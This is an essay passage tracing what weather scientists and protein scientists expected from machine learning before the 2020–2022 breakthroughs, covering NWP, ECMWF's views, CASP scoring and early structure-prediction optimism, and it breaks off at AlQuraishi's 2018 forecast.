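# Expert doubts about machine learning in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, and how they fared

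## How weather and protein structures were predicted before 2020

Weather forecasters predict the state of the atmosphere several days ahead, and protein scientists predict the three-dimensional shapes of protein molecules, which are hard to observe directly. For decades both fields combined physical theory with large archives of measurements. Around 2020, leading weather scientists thought it unlikely that machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, would soon rival their forecasts, and protein scientists expected accurate structure prediction to take most of another decade. AlphaFold2, a program from the company DeepMind, disproved the expectation about proteins in November 2020, and several machine-learning weather models disproved much of the expectation about forecasts in 2022. How wrong the experts were depends on details such as which part of the prediction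 process a model took over and which accuracy measures it did well on.

### The steps of a weather forecast

Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed measuring the current state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate what it would do next, a method now called numerical weather prediction (NWP). Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand in 1922, with limited success. A Princeton group ran the first computer forecasts in 1950, on past weather, and forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time ones in 1954. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimated in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that modern NWP uses about half a billion grid points per time step.

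A forecast starts with observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, radar and satellites. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues point out in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021) that the millions of observations arriving each day still don't fully describe the atmosphere. Coverage is thin over oceans and empty land, and many satellite instruments measure radiation, from which forecasters have to infer temperature or humidity.

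The equations, however, need a value for every quantity at every grid point, which data assimilation supplies. Forecasters take a short forecast from a few hours earlier, compare it with the observations that have come in since, and adjust it to match them as closely as the known errors in both allow. They call the result the analysis. Since 1997, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used a version that works across time as well as space, searching for the starting state whose evolution over the following hours best fits all the readings. The physical model is therefore used both to estimate the present state of the atmosphere and to forecast from it. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025) class assimilation as the hardest part of the chain for machine learning to replace, and solving the equations as one of the easier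 parts.

The computer then advances the analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's current state, in small time steps by solving the equations for the motion of air, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, density and temperature. The equations cannot resolve anything smaller than a grid box, such as a thundercloud or a patch of turbulence, so numerical weather prediction (NWP) has always also relied on simplified formulas that modellers tune against experience.

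In the last step, statistical methods correct the model's output by removing systematic errors and adapting its coarse grid forecasts to particular places. Machine learning had been used for such corrections for many years before 2020.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow. To estimate the uncertainty, centres also run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, and measure how far they spread. All of this takes a lot of computing power. A single ten-day forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, according to *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), which set up a common dataset and scoring scheme for learned forecasts. The high-resolution single forecast is called HRES.

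### Keeping score, and the archive that made training possible

Most comparisons between learned and physical models have been in the medium range, roughly 3 to 15 days ahead. Forecasters commonly score these forecasts on Z500, the height at which air pressure has dropped to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. This height averages around 5.5 kilometres, and a map of it shows the broad pattern of highs and lows. Z500 varies smoothly from place to place, and a good forecast of it does not guarantee a good forecast of rain.

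One standard score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). If f is the forecast value at a grid point and t the true one, then

RMSE = √ average of (f − t)²

where the average runs over the globe, with less weight for the small grid boxes near the poles. Rasp and colleagues scored the IFS this way for 2017 and 2018. Converted into metres of height, its Z500 error was about 16 at three days and 34 at five. Using the average map for that week of the year gives an error of about 83 metres, and assuming that today's map will simply persist gives about 95 metres at three days, so any useful method has to beat both. The squaring has a side effect. A forecast that places a sharp storm slightly wrong pays twice, for the storm it invented and for the one it missed, while a blurred forecast gets off more lightly. RMSE therefore rewards smoothness, and a network trained to minimise it tends to produce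 smooth maps.

The other common score, anomaly correlation, measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the pattern that occurred, with 100% for a perfect match. Bauer and colleagues treat values above 60% as useful and above 80% as highly accurate. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts, including the 2019 upgrade*, found that the IFS kept its Z500 correlation over Europe above 80% out to 7 days, on a twelve-month average, in 2018. That was the highest value up to then, though they attributed it partly to 2018 having been an easier year to predict. The range of useful forecasts had grown slowly for decades, by about one day per decade, so learned models had to match a standard that was still rising.

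Machine learning also needed examples, and the weather services had unintentionally done most of the work of preparing them. The old daily analyses make a poor training set because centres keep changing the software that produces them. A reanalysis avoids this by running one fixed system over decades of past observations. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, uses the version of the IFS that was in operation for most of 2016. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system processes observations in twelve-hour windows, using a short forecast to carry information from each window into the next. It produces hourly maps of the global atmosphere on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 levels. In 2020 the public record began in 1979, and ECMWF has since extended it back to January 1940. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, so they learn from maps produced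 partly by a physical model.

### What a protein structure is, and what folding is

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds, and their order is called its sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Sequences are cheap to read from genomes, but determining a structure takes slow and uncertain laboratory work, usually by X-ray crystallography. Researchers deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). *Numerical Encodings of Amino Acids in Multivariate Gaussian Modeling* gave the totals in November 2018 as more than 120 million known sequences and about 130,000 structures.

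The hope of predicting protein structures by computer goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, whose 1961 refolding experiment showed that a protein's sequence encodes its folded shape. The phrase "the protein folding problem" came to cover three questions, which Dill and MacCallum (2012) separate in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*: what physical code links sequence to structure, how a chain folds so fast, and, as a practical matter, how to compute the structure from the sequence. The puzzle about speed comes from Cyrus Levinthal. A chain of 100 amino acids that tried shapes at random would need something like 10^52 years to find its folded shape, yet most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

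People often confuse predicting a protein's final shape with explaining how the chain folds into it. A program can predict the shape correctly without explaining the folding. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, compare a successful predictor to a new laboratory technique for determining structures, which is very useful but does not resolve Levinthal's paradox. A scientist who doubted that anyone would soon explain folding could therefore have been right even while predictions became excellent.

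### Three older routes to a structure

The most dependable way to predict a protein's structure was to use the known structure of a related protein as a template. Related proteins keep much the same shape even after their sequences have drifted far apart, so if the PDB held a relative of the target, a modeller could align the two sequences and copy the relative's structure. Much of the field's progress around 2000 came from better search tools, which found increasingly distant relatives. The method was of little use for a protein with no recognisable relative in the archive.

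Physics-based methods could, in principle, work for any protein. The folded state should be the one with the lowest free energy, so a program can either search for low-energy shapes or simulate the atoms under Newton's laws until the chain folds. Researchers using Anton, a supercomputer built for such simulations, folded 12 small proteins to within 4.5 ångströms of the experimental structures (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Simulation from scratch stayed limited to chains of about 10 to 80 amino acids because the energy formulas are approximate and the number of possible shapes is enormous. Fragment assembly was a compromise that cut the sequence into short overlapping pieces, looked up similar pieces in the PDB, and used a scoring function to pick the most plausible way of joining them.

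A third source of information was evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit and a matching mutation in the other may restore it, so the two positions tend to change together. Researchers look for such pairs by lining up many related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Enough correctly inferred contacts would determine the protein's shape. For a long time the inferences were poor, and *Correlated Mutations* reported in 2010 that their accuracy hardly exceeded 20%. Much of the error came from indirect correlation. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may change together even though they don't touch.

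The remedy was to fit all the pairs at once. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, used a model from statistical physics that gives each possible sequence A₁…A_L a probability

P(A₁…A_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σ e_ij(A_i, A_j) + Σ h_i(A_i) ]

Here h_i describes which amino acids position i favours by itself, e_ij describes the direct coupling between positions i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fitted model must reproduce the observed pair frequencies while otherwise keeping the probabilities as even as possible. Strong direct couplings predicted contact well. Marks and colleagues used them to compute structures for 15 proteins of 48 to 258 amino acids, with errors of 2.7 to 4.8 Å over at least two-thirds of each chain. They used no templates, but they needed thousands of related sequences per protein and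 finished the models with standard physics software. The approach gave rough shapes for larger proteins than simulation could handle, and it turned structure prediction into a problem of finding patterns in data.

### CASP and the GDT_TS scale

In the early 1990s several groups announced successes that did not hold up in use. Some turned out to have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded in 1994 by starting CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins, called targets, whose structures they have not yet released or finished solving. Modelling groups typically get three weeks to send in predictions. Assessors, who know the groups only by number, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. For the 2018 round, *Target highlights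 in CASP13* lists 75 suggested targets from 36 laboratories in 14 countries. CASP classes a target as template-based modelling if the Protein Data Bank contains a related structure that modellers can use as a template, and otherwise as free modelling, which is much harder.

CASP's main score is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds what percentage of the amino acids, each represented by one backbone carbon atom, lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 30% fall within 1 Å, 55% within 2, 75% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 65. When one section of a prediction is badly misplaced, GDT_TS still counts the accurate parts, whereas an RMSE-type measure would largely reflect the misplaced section.

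In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the scores. A score of about 20 means the model is largely random, 50 means its overall shape is right, and 70 means its shape is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct, and above 95 the model is as good as one built from experimental data. Bouatta and colleagues are somewhat stricter, requiring 70 for a correct overall shape and 90 for correct atomic details.

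On this scale, predictions improved steadily until 2002 and then changed little overall until 2016. Dill and MacCallum estimated in 2012 that for about 10% of targets the best predictions reached 85, which is accurate enough to guide biochemical work or start a drug-discovery programme.

### Learning from examples, and what a doubter might mean

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it requires pairs of inputs and correct outputs, but no equations of motion or energy. In a small demonstration by Rasp and colleagues, the input was a pair of global maps, one of Z500 and one of temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres, and the output was the same pair of maps some time later. The network had 313,858 weights. A training program runs the network on a past date, measures how far its output is from the ERA5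 map, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the archive. The test uses years left out of training. A network can be trained to predict five days ahead directly, or to predict six hours ahead and then run twenty times, each time starting from its previous output. For proteins, the input is typically an MSA, the output is a set of distances or a full structure, and the PDB provides the correct answers.

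A scientific problem is ripe for machine learning if the available data, scoring and methods are good enough for it to work soon. Bouatta and colleagues list three properties that made board and video games suit machine learning (a huge space to search, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data) and find that protein structure prediction shares some of them. They wrote after AlphaFold2 had succeeded, and even then the match was only partial, since about 175,000 structures is very few compared with the number of shapes a protein chain could take. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both had a clear measure of success, but it was harder to judge beforehand whether they had enough data. Four decades of hourly weather maps provide some 350,000 examples, but neighbouring hours look alike. Rasp and colleagues estimated that the number of really different situations might be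 nearer 15,000, and they could not say whether that was enough.

Doubts about machine learning in these fields come in three kinds, and different evidence counts against each.

- **It cannot be done.** A single success, at any date, refutes this. Few people put it so flatly, although Lupas and colleagues recall that the long standstill at CASP led some to wonder whether a solution would ever come.
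- **It cannot be done soon.** This is a forecast, and checking it requires a date and a definite goal. Schultz and colleagues thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". They had in mind a network that replaces the whole chain from raw observations to finished forecast. A learned model that starts from ECMWF's analysis achieves something less than that.
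- **It cannot be done without physics.** Here the objection is to the means. Schultz and colleagues name the lack of physical constraints as one of two core arguments against deep learning among weather and climate researchers. Bauer and colleagues had earlier made a narrower claim of this type, that "purely statistical methods to assign an uncertainty to the forecast are inadequate".

The doubt about physics is the hardest to test because physics can enter a network indirectly, through its training data. A network trained on ERA5 contains no equations of motion, but the IFS used those equations to fill in the maps the network learned from.

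## What weather scientists wrote about learned forecasts, 2018 to 2021

Before 2018, weather scientists mostly used neural networks for parts of forecasting, such as correcting a physical model's output or speeding up one of its components. A few then began to ask whether a network could make the whole global forecast. In *Weather and climate forecasting with neural networks* (March 2019), Scher and Messori called the complete replacement of numerical weather prediction a "holy grail". They wrote that scientists had long thought such forecasting unfeasible, and that opinions "may diverge on if and when this will happen".

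The surviving written opinions come from a fairly small group of people. Most of them had built a learned forecast or worked with someone who had, and the doubters and optimists often helped one another.

### ECMWF's first learned forecasts, 2018

Dueben and Bauer (2018), both at ECMWF, asked in *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models* whether a neural network trained on atmospheric data could compete with models built on physics. They built what they called a toy model to identify the difficulties, and didn't intend it to rival operational forecasts.

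Dueben and Bauer started with an artificial atmosphere, a set of equations that meteorologists use to test new methods. It has 8 large-scale variables, 64 medium-scale ones and 512 small-scale ones, and the network received only the 8 large-scale ones. After training on two million examples, their best network made reasonable forecasts. A conventional model that solved the equations for the same 8 variables, leaving out the smaller scales, was more accurate than the network at first but less accurate later. Dueben and Bauer thought it should be possible to do better, since in this case they knew the true equations, but they couldn't see how to build that knowledge into the network.

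For the real atmosphere they took hourly maps of Z500 from the ERA5 archive. The period from January 2010 to August 2017 gave them 67,200 maps. They reduced each map to 60 by 31 points, spaced 6 degrees apart, which is about 670 kilometres at the equator. The network had to predict how much Z500 would change at each point over the next hour. To forecast further ahead, they added the predicted change to the current map, fed the new map back in, and repeated this 120 times to reach day five. They combined the changes with a standard formula from conventional modelling,

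Z_{n+1} = Z_n + (23 Δ_n − 16 Δ_{n−1} + 5 Δ_{n−2}) / 12

where Z_n is the map at hour n and Δ_n is the change that the network predicts from that map.

They tried two designs. A "global" network took in all 1,860 points at once. A "local" network took in a square of at most 9 by 9 points and predicted the change at the centre. They used the same local network over nearly the whole globe and gave it the latitude and longitude as extra inputs. Averaged over ten forecasts, the local network's error stayed below that of a "no change" forecast for the full five days, while the global network hardly improved on no change.

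The local network also beat a very coarse version of the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, but only at the start of the forecast. Part of that early lead may be an artefact, because the IFS run used an even coarser grid than the network, and converting its output for the comparison introduced an error at hour zero.

With the larger squares, the forecasts also broke down as chequerboard patterns grew near the poles. Holding the polar values fixed kept the runs stable for up to about two weeks, and no design lasted longer. Adding the temperature near the ground as a second variable did not improve the Z500 forecasts. Dueben and Bauer got much worse results when they trained networks to take steps longer than an hour, and they expected finer grids to need even shorter steps.

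They wrote that it was an open question whether a learned system would "ever be competitive" with the best physical models. They were more pessimistic about medium-range and long-range forecasts and about climate, writing that it "will be difficult for these models to compete". They argued that a competitive network would have to represent weather features of every relevant size across the globe, capture how features of different sizes affect one another, and follow long chains of cause and effect, such as tropical storms setting off waves that later shift the jet stream. They recommended starting with short-term and perhaps regional forecasts.

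Their pessimistic sentence was about networks like their own, which learn the rate of change at each grid point. They said it might not apply to networks that predict only large patterns such as El Niño. In their introduction, they also conceded that physics-based global models "may become obsolete". In this best-known early doubt from inside ECMWF, they predicted difficulty but gave no date and did not claim that the task was impossible.

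### Two doubters in 2020

By 2020 Dueben was coordinating ECMWF's work on machine learning. Dueben, in *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of lecture slides from that year, showed the 2018 network's forecast beside the real weather and invited the audience to guess which was which. He then asked, "Is this the future?" and answered, "Unlikely…". He gave three reasons:

1. The simulations were unstable, and it was unclear how to make a network respect conservation laws, such as those for mass and energy.
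2. Nobody knew how to make the networks more complex or how to get the interactions between weather features right.
3. Only about 40 years of data existed.

Scher and Messori had already tried to measure how much the third problem mattered. They trained networks on up to 800 years of simulated weather from simplified climate models. One-day forecasts improved as the training record grew to about 200 years, roughly five times the length of the satellite-era record, and improved little after that. They tested only one network design, so the result is weak evidence of how much data a better design would need.

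Below his three reasons, Dueben added that there was "a lot of progress at the moment". On another slide he asked what machine learning in weather prediction would look like in ten years. He drew a scale from no long-term effect to the replacement of conventional models, and said the uncertainty was "still very large". His "Unlikely" was therefore a best guess that did not rule out full replacement.

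He was also much more hopeful about nowcasting, forecasting the next few hours. Over such short periods, errors have no time to build up and interactions between weather features matter less. Nowcasting also needs only local predictions, so each region adds more independent training examples.

The slides also contain a technical suggestion that looks better now than it probably did in 2020. The most successful networks of the day came from image recognition and were designed for a flat, regular grid, whereas ECMWF's model uses an irregular grid on a sphere. Under "Solution" Dueben wrote three question marks, then "Maybe Geometric deep learning and Graph Neural Networks", a lead from a student's master's thesis. A graph neural network works on linked points that can lie anywhere, including on a sphere. Two of the successful models of 2022 used this design.

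Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist who had earlier led the development of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF, took a much firmer position in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030*, an essay dated 11 June 2020. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that artificial intelligence would replace NWP altogether for medium-range forecasts. For forecasts 7 to 10 days ahead, he did not believe AI would "ever compete seriously with NWP". He cared about that range because relief agencies need about a week's warning to move supplies before a disaster.

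Palmer gave two arguments, which he regarded as two ways of seeing the same point. One was that matching the skill of a good physical model would take an unrealistic amount of training data. A simple way to forecast from records alone is to find a past day that resembled today and look at what followed. Palmer cited a 1994 estimate that it would take about 10^30 years of observations to find two weather maps of the Northern Hemisphere that agree to within observational error.

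Palmer also expected a network trained on limited past data to do well only when the important information lay in the broad patterns that account for most of the variation between weather maps. Forecasters can calculate which small changes to today's estimate of the atmosphere would most improve next week's forecast. These tend to be small-scale features that grow into large weather systems, and they differ from one day to the next. They account for so little of the total variation that they can look, statistically, like noise, and Palmer expected a network to do badly when a forecast depended on them.

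He was thinking mainly of reliable probabilities for violent and unusual weather, which are harder to achieve than a low average error on Z500, but he didn't limit his conclusion to such cases.

Palmer wanted machine learning to replace the high-resolution regional models that national weather services run, and thought those models should probably have no operational role by 2030. He also noted that learned methods were starting to compete with physical models on seasonal forecasts, though he attributed this to how poor the physical forecasts were at that range. For global forecasts, he proposed spending far more on physical models, to run ensembles of at least 50 members on a grid of 1 to 3 kilometres.

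### What the optimists claimed

Jonathan Weyn and Dale Durran at the University of Washington and Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research, were the most persistent optimists. According to PreventionWeb's *A.I. model shows promise to generate faster, more accurate weather forecasts*, Caruana proposed to the Washington group that it forecast from past weather without using physical laws. Weyn was taking a machine-learning course at the time and decided to try it.

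The first results from Weyn, Durran and Caruana were about as modest as ECMWF's. In *Can machines learn to predict weather?* (2019), they reported realistic-looking 14-day forecasts from networks with no explicit knowledge of physics. In *Deep Learning for Weather Prediction* (2020), presented at a conference that January, they said that their networks easily beat three simple standards up to three days ahead: no change, the average for the time of year, and a very simple physical model. They also said that the networks did not beat an operational forecast model.

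Two months later, Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2020) presented a considerably better model in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*. They projected the globe onto the six faces of a cube, which gave the network nearly regular grids and removed the trouble at the poles. The network had about 670,000 weights and predicted four variables, twelve hours at a time. During training they fed its output back in once and penalised the errors over the full day, so that it learned to cope with its own mistakes. All of the roughly 210 four-week test forecasts stayed stable, as did year-long runs. Dueben's slides, which date from May 2020 or later, still listed instability as the first reason for doubt.

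In Weyn and colleagues' tests, the new network was more accurate than a version of the IFS with a 2.8-degree grid at every range they could compare. It was less accurate than ECMWF's operational model and an IFS version with a 1.9-degree grid, about the same as its own. They warned that the coarse IFS versions, whose forecasts Dueben had supplied, were weak benchmarks because ECMWF had tuned their formulas for clouds and turbulence for a much finer grid. They estimated that the network was still two to three days behind the operational model. Its Z500 forecast was better than the average for the time of year until about day 7, compared with about day 9 for the operational model. Their best network a year earlier had managed 5 days, so they had roughly halved the gap. The new network's forecasts were also too smooth and underestimated the stationary highs that bring droughts and heatwaves.

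Weyn and colleagues' network produced a four-week global forecast in less than two tenths of a second on one graphics processor, so an ensemble of 1,000 such forecasts would take about three minutes. They estimated that the IFS on a similar grid, run somewhat inefficiently on one 36-core computer, would need 16 days for the same job. They saw "great promise" in learned models for very large ensembles. They were not surprised that the operational model was more accurate, and they did not say whether or when that would change.

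Weyn (2021), in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, followed this up with an ensemble of 320 six-week forecasts that took three seconds to compute. Most of the variety among the forecasts came from training 32 slightly different networks. Over land, the ensemble was only modestly worse than ECMWF's at week 4 and at weeks 5 to 6, but the gap was larger at shorter ranges. It was easier to come close at the longer ranges because physical forecasts have little skill there either. Palmer had given much the same reason for the success of learned methods with seasonal forecasts.

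In a talk on 13 October 2021, *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2021), Durran made the boldest claim of the period, that learned weather prediction had "the potential to revolutionize weather forecasting". He compared it with the arrival of numerical weather prediction in the 1950s. His network used six or seven variables as flat maps on a grid of about 150 kilometres, whereas ECMWF's ensemble used nine variables on 91 levels at 18 kilometres. He expected the benefit to come from larger ensembles, which would better describe the range of possible weather and catch more extreme events, and perhaps from better handling of processes such as clouds, which physical models represent crudely. He did not say when this might happen. The first of the models that changed ECMWF's view appeared four months later.

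### Schultz and colleagues on replacing the whole chain

People often cite a February 2021 review by Schultz and colleagues, of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, as the typical expert view just before the breakthrough. They warned that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed", but they were referring to replacing the whole chain from observations to finished forecasts with machine learning.

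Later readers have tended to overlook that detail. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, quoted the same words as describing what learned forecasts would need to compete with physics-based ones, which is a lesser goal.

Schultz and colleagues found that the few existing attempts to replace the whole forecasting chain either predicted no more than about 24 hours ahead or used only a small part of the available observations. They listed several properties of weather data that make the task hard. Rain, temperature and cloud follow quite different statistical distributions. Variables may be correlated only under some conditions, so temperatures at two heights may rise and fall together on a summer day but not on a winter night. Thunderstorms can form and vanish within the forecast period. Instruments drift or fail.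 Extreme events are rare, and a network learning to predict very heavy rain in Germany (more than 25 millimetres in an hour) would have fewer than ten cases per decade at any one place.

They could point to partial solutions in machine learning for most of these problems, but they found no method that dealt with all of them at once. They also thought such a system would probably succeed only if its builders gave it some prior knowledge, either as physical constraints or as specially prepared inputs.

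They also criticised other sceptics. At a workshop in Oxford in September 2019, they had noticed that weather and climate researchers still had reservations about deep learning. They blamed some of this on colleagues who had tried very simple networks, got poor results, and used those results to discredit far more powerful networks.

Schultz and colleagues chose the harder goal, the full task from observations to a specific forecast product. They believed it suited deep learning better than replacing only the physical model in the middle, because grids and time steps belong to conventional methods. The successful models of 2022 replaced the physical model and kept the grid. Schultz and colleagues concluded their review by writing that learned systems might one day equal or beat existing forecasts for particular users, but that whether such systems would replace most or all of numerical weather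 prediction "cannot be answered at this point".

### What ECMWF planned, and how its staff later described it

In January 2021 ECMWF, the leading forecasting centre, published *Machine learning at ECMWF*, a ten-year roadmap whose eleven authors included Dueben and Bauer. It has 13 milestones up to 2025, nearly all of them organisational: a yearly conference, suitable hardware, training courses, a dedicated team, at least four benchmark datasets, and at least five machine-learning applications in daily operation by the end of 2023. The roadmap leaves out scientific milestones because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs".

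"Machine learning at ECMWF: A roadmap for the next 10 years" (2021) envisaged machine learning "fully integrated into NWP and climate services" by 2031, which assumes that numerical weather prediction (NWP) would still be in use. It neither planned for machine learning to replace NWP entirely nor ruled that out, though it promised to identify "application areas for which machine learning approaches will not beat existing solutions". The applications it considered most likely to enter daily use within three years were processing observations, correcting systematic errors during data assimilation, imitating single components of the IFS (ECMWF's forecasting model), improving the IFS's output, and managing the computer system.

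An appendix lists 25 projects under way. One uses neural networks to make forecasts and had so far produced the 2018 toy model and the WeatherBench dataset. Its next step was to explore irregular grids with EPFL, a Swiss university. Dueben introduced the roadmap in *The next 10 years of machine learning at ECMWF*, where his worked example was a network that imitates the part of the IFS that calculates the drag certain atmospheric waves exert on the wind.

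The roadmap also described Earth scientists as "sometimes defensive", seeing machine learning as a threat rather than an addition to their tools. Some also distrusted methods that offered no physical understanding.

Five ECMWF staff members gave the plainest account of its view in a June 2023 post on its website, *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023). They recalled that for several years learned models had only matched a very coarse version of the IFS, with a grid of around 200 kilometres. The preliminary conclusion had been that the problem was interesting but unlikely to lead to operational use, "so it was not a wise investment of ECMWF resources". Then, between February 2022 and April 2023, "the situation changed rapidly". They joked that the roadmap had tried "to do the impossible" by predicting a decade of the field, and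 that they now had extra routes to add to it.

This is a recollection, and none of the five had signed the roadmap. But it fits the roadmap's single line on learned forecasts, and an organisation has little reason to invent its own misjudgement. The judgement was also partly about money. ECMWF could have thought success fairly unlikely and still paid for a serious attempt, because success would have made forecasts much cheaper. By this account it chose not to, and most of the models that changed its view came from large technology companies.

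### The statements compared

Hardly any of these people gave a date, so it is hard to say how wrong they were about timing. Palmer's "ever" is the easiest claim to test, since one success at days 7 to 10 would refute it. Dueben and Bauer's "difficult" is compatible with almost any outcome. The table leaves out participants' opinions from an October 2020 workshop, which belong with the other expert surveys.

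| Source | Date | Claim | Target | Strength | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueben and Bauer | October 2018 | Competing with physical models "will be difficult" | Medium-range and longer global forecasts by networks that step a grid forward | Moderate; "ever" left open | None |
| Scher and Messori | March 2019 | Opinions differ on "if and when" networks will replace NWP | Complete replacement of NWP models | Neutral | None |
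| Weyn and colleagues | March 2020 | Learned models hold "great promise" | Very large, fast ensembles | Hopeful; concede lower accuracy | None |
| Palmer | June 2020 | Replacement "extremely unlikely"; AI will not "ever compete seriously" | Replacement in the medium range; competition at days 7 to 10 | Very strong | None for days 7 to 10; the essay as a whole looks to 2030 |
| Dueben | 2020 | "Unlikely" to be the future | Replacing conventional forecast systems | Moderate; "very large" uncertainty | None; a separate slide looks ten years ahead |
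| ECMWF | January 2021 | Machine learning will be "fully integrated" into NWP | Parts of the existing forecasting process | A plan; silent on full replacement | 2031 |
| Schultz and colleagues | February 2021 | "Fundamental breakthroughs" needed first | The whole chain from observations to finished forecasts | Moderate; final answer left open | None |
| Durran and colleagues | October 2021 | "Potential to revolutionize weather forecasting" | Faster forecasts, larger ensembles, extreme events | Strong hope, stated as potential | None |
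| Chantry and colleagues | June 2023, looking back | Operational use had seemed unlikely, so "not a wise investment" | Daily use of learned forecasts at ECMWF | Fairly strong; "preliminary" | None |

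## What protein scientists expected before AlphaFold2

Protein scientists left a more exact record of their expectations than weather scientists did, mainly because of Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist. In December 2018, just after competing in CASP, the field's blind prediction contest, he wrote down a score and roughly when he thought predictions might reach it. Two years later he checked his forecast and reported that he had been wrong. Most earlier writers had discussed whether the problem counted as solved, without giving dates, and some had long been optimistic.

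### Optimists and sceptics before 2018

Zhang and Skolnick made the most concrete optimistic argument in January 2005, in *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB*. They asked whether the Protein Data Bank (PDB) already held enough examples to solve the problem. At the end of 2003 it had about 23,000 structures and was gaining some 300 a month, but the share of new structures with an unfamiliar overall shape had fallen from 27% in 1995 to 5% in 2001. If the PDB already held nearly all the shapes that proteins take, predicting a structure would mean finding the right entry and adapting it.

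Zhang and Skolnick tested this on 1,489 proteins of 41 to 200 amino acids. Each had a single domain, meaning a stretch of chain that folds into a compact unit by itself. For each protein, they excluded its recognisable relatives from the archive and picked the remaining structures that most resembled it, always finding a similar one. On average, these templates matched 82% of the chain with an error of 2.5 Å. Their program then cut the templates into fragments, rearranged them and filled the gaps. The best of its top five models for each protein had an average error of 2.25 Å, which they likened to that of a low-resolution experiment. The error exceeded 6 Å in only two cases.

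However, the researchers had found the templates by comparing the archive with the target's real structure, which nobody has when making a real prediction. When their program had to find templates from the sequence, it succeeded for only about two-thirds of the proteins, even counting any model within 6.5 Å of the real structure as a success. The templates found by comparing structures shared on average only 13% of their amino acids with the target, so they were hard to identify from sequence.

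Zhang and Skolnick concluded that better search programs could "in principle" solve the problem for single-domain proteins, though they didn't say when this would happen. They thought that the field already had enough data and that the hard part was recognising the right structure. AlphaFold2's success doesn't quite confirm that the data was sufficient, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures, some seven times as many as the archive held in 2003. Fifteen years later, Dueben and Palmer cited a shortage of data as a main reason to doubt machine-learning weather forecasts.

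In 2007 a journal asked Ken Dill, a biophysicist at the University of California, San Francisco, and four co-authors when the protein folding problem would be solved. They gave no year in their reply, *The protein folding problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2007), but argued that scientists had already settled the central questions of principle and some of the practical ones. Public web programs could often predict the structures of small proteins, those with fewer than about 90 amino acids, to within 2 to 6 Å. In 2005 David Baker's group had reduced the error to below 1.5 Å for some small proteins. But Dill and his co-authors listed achieving errors "routinely better than 3 Å" among the remaining challenges, along with predicting the structures of large proteins made of several domains and proteins that sit in cell membranes.

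They also mentioned a conjecture, probably Robert Baldwin's, that understanding how a chain folds might lead to fast programs for predicting its final shape. But accurate prediction came first, and the explanation of folding is still incomplete.

In 2005, the magazine *Science* listed protein folding among the 125 biggest unsolved problems. Three years later, according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*, *Science* ran an article with a headline describing the problem as solved, "sort of".

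Dill and MacCallum were more cautious in 2012. Since the best predictions were accurate enough to use for only about a tenth of CASP targets, they called the rest a continuing challenge. They no longer thought it useful to ask whether the problem was solved, because it had grown into a field of research. They also wanted better physics-based methods, because the archive contained too little information about protein motion, membrane proteins and proteins without a fixed shape. In a single sentence, they listed new ways of inferring contacts from related sequences among the promising developments, and those methods led to most of the progress of the next eight years.

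The most confident prediction came from outside the field. *Fortune* (2020) describes a film from 2016 in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells his colleague David Silver that they could solve protein folding. "I am sure we can do that now," he said. He was filmed before the result, so hindsight can't have influenced what he said. But *Fortune* published the remark on the day DeepMind announced its success, and magazines have little reason to report the confident remarks of founders whose projects failed. The film shows that at least one well-placed person expected success, but not that a careful observer in 2016 had good grounds to agree with him.

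### AlQuraishi's forecast of December 2018

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018, and its original AlphaFold ranked highest on the hardest targets, those without a usable template. AlQuraishi, whose own neural network did badly in the same competition, tried to work out in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) how large DeepMind's advance was and where it might lead.

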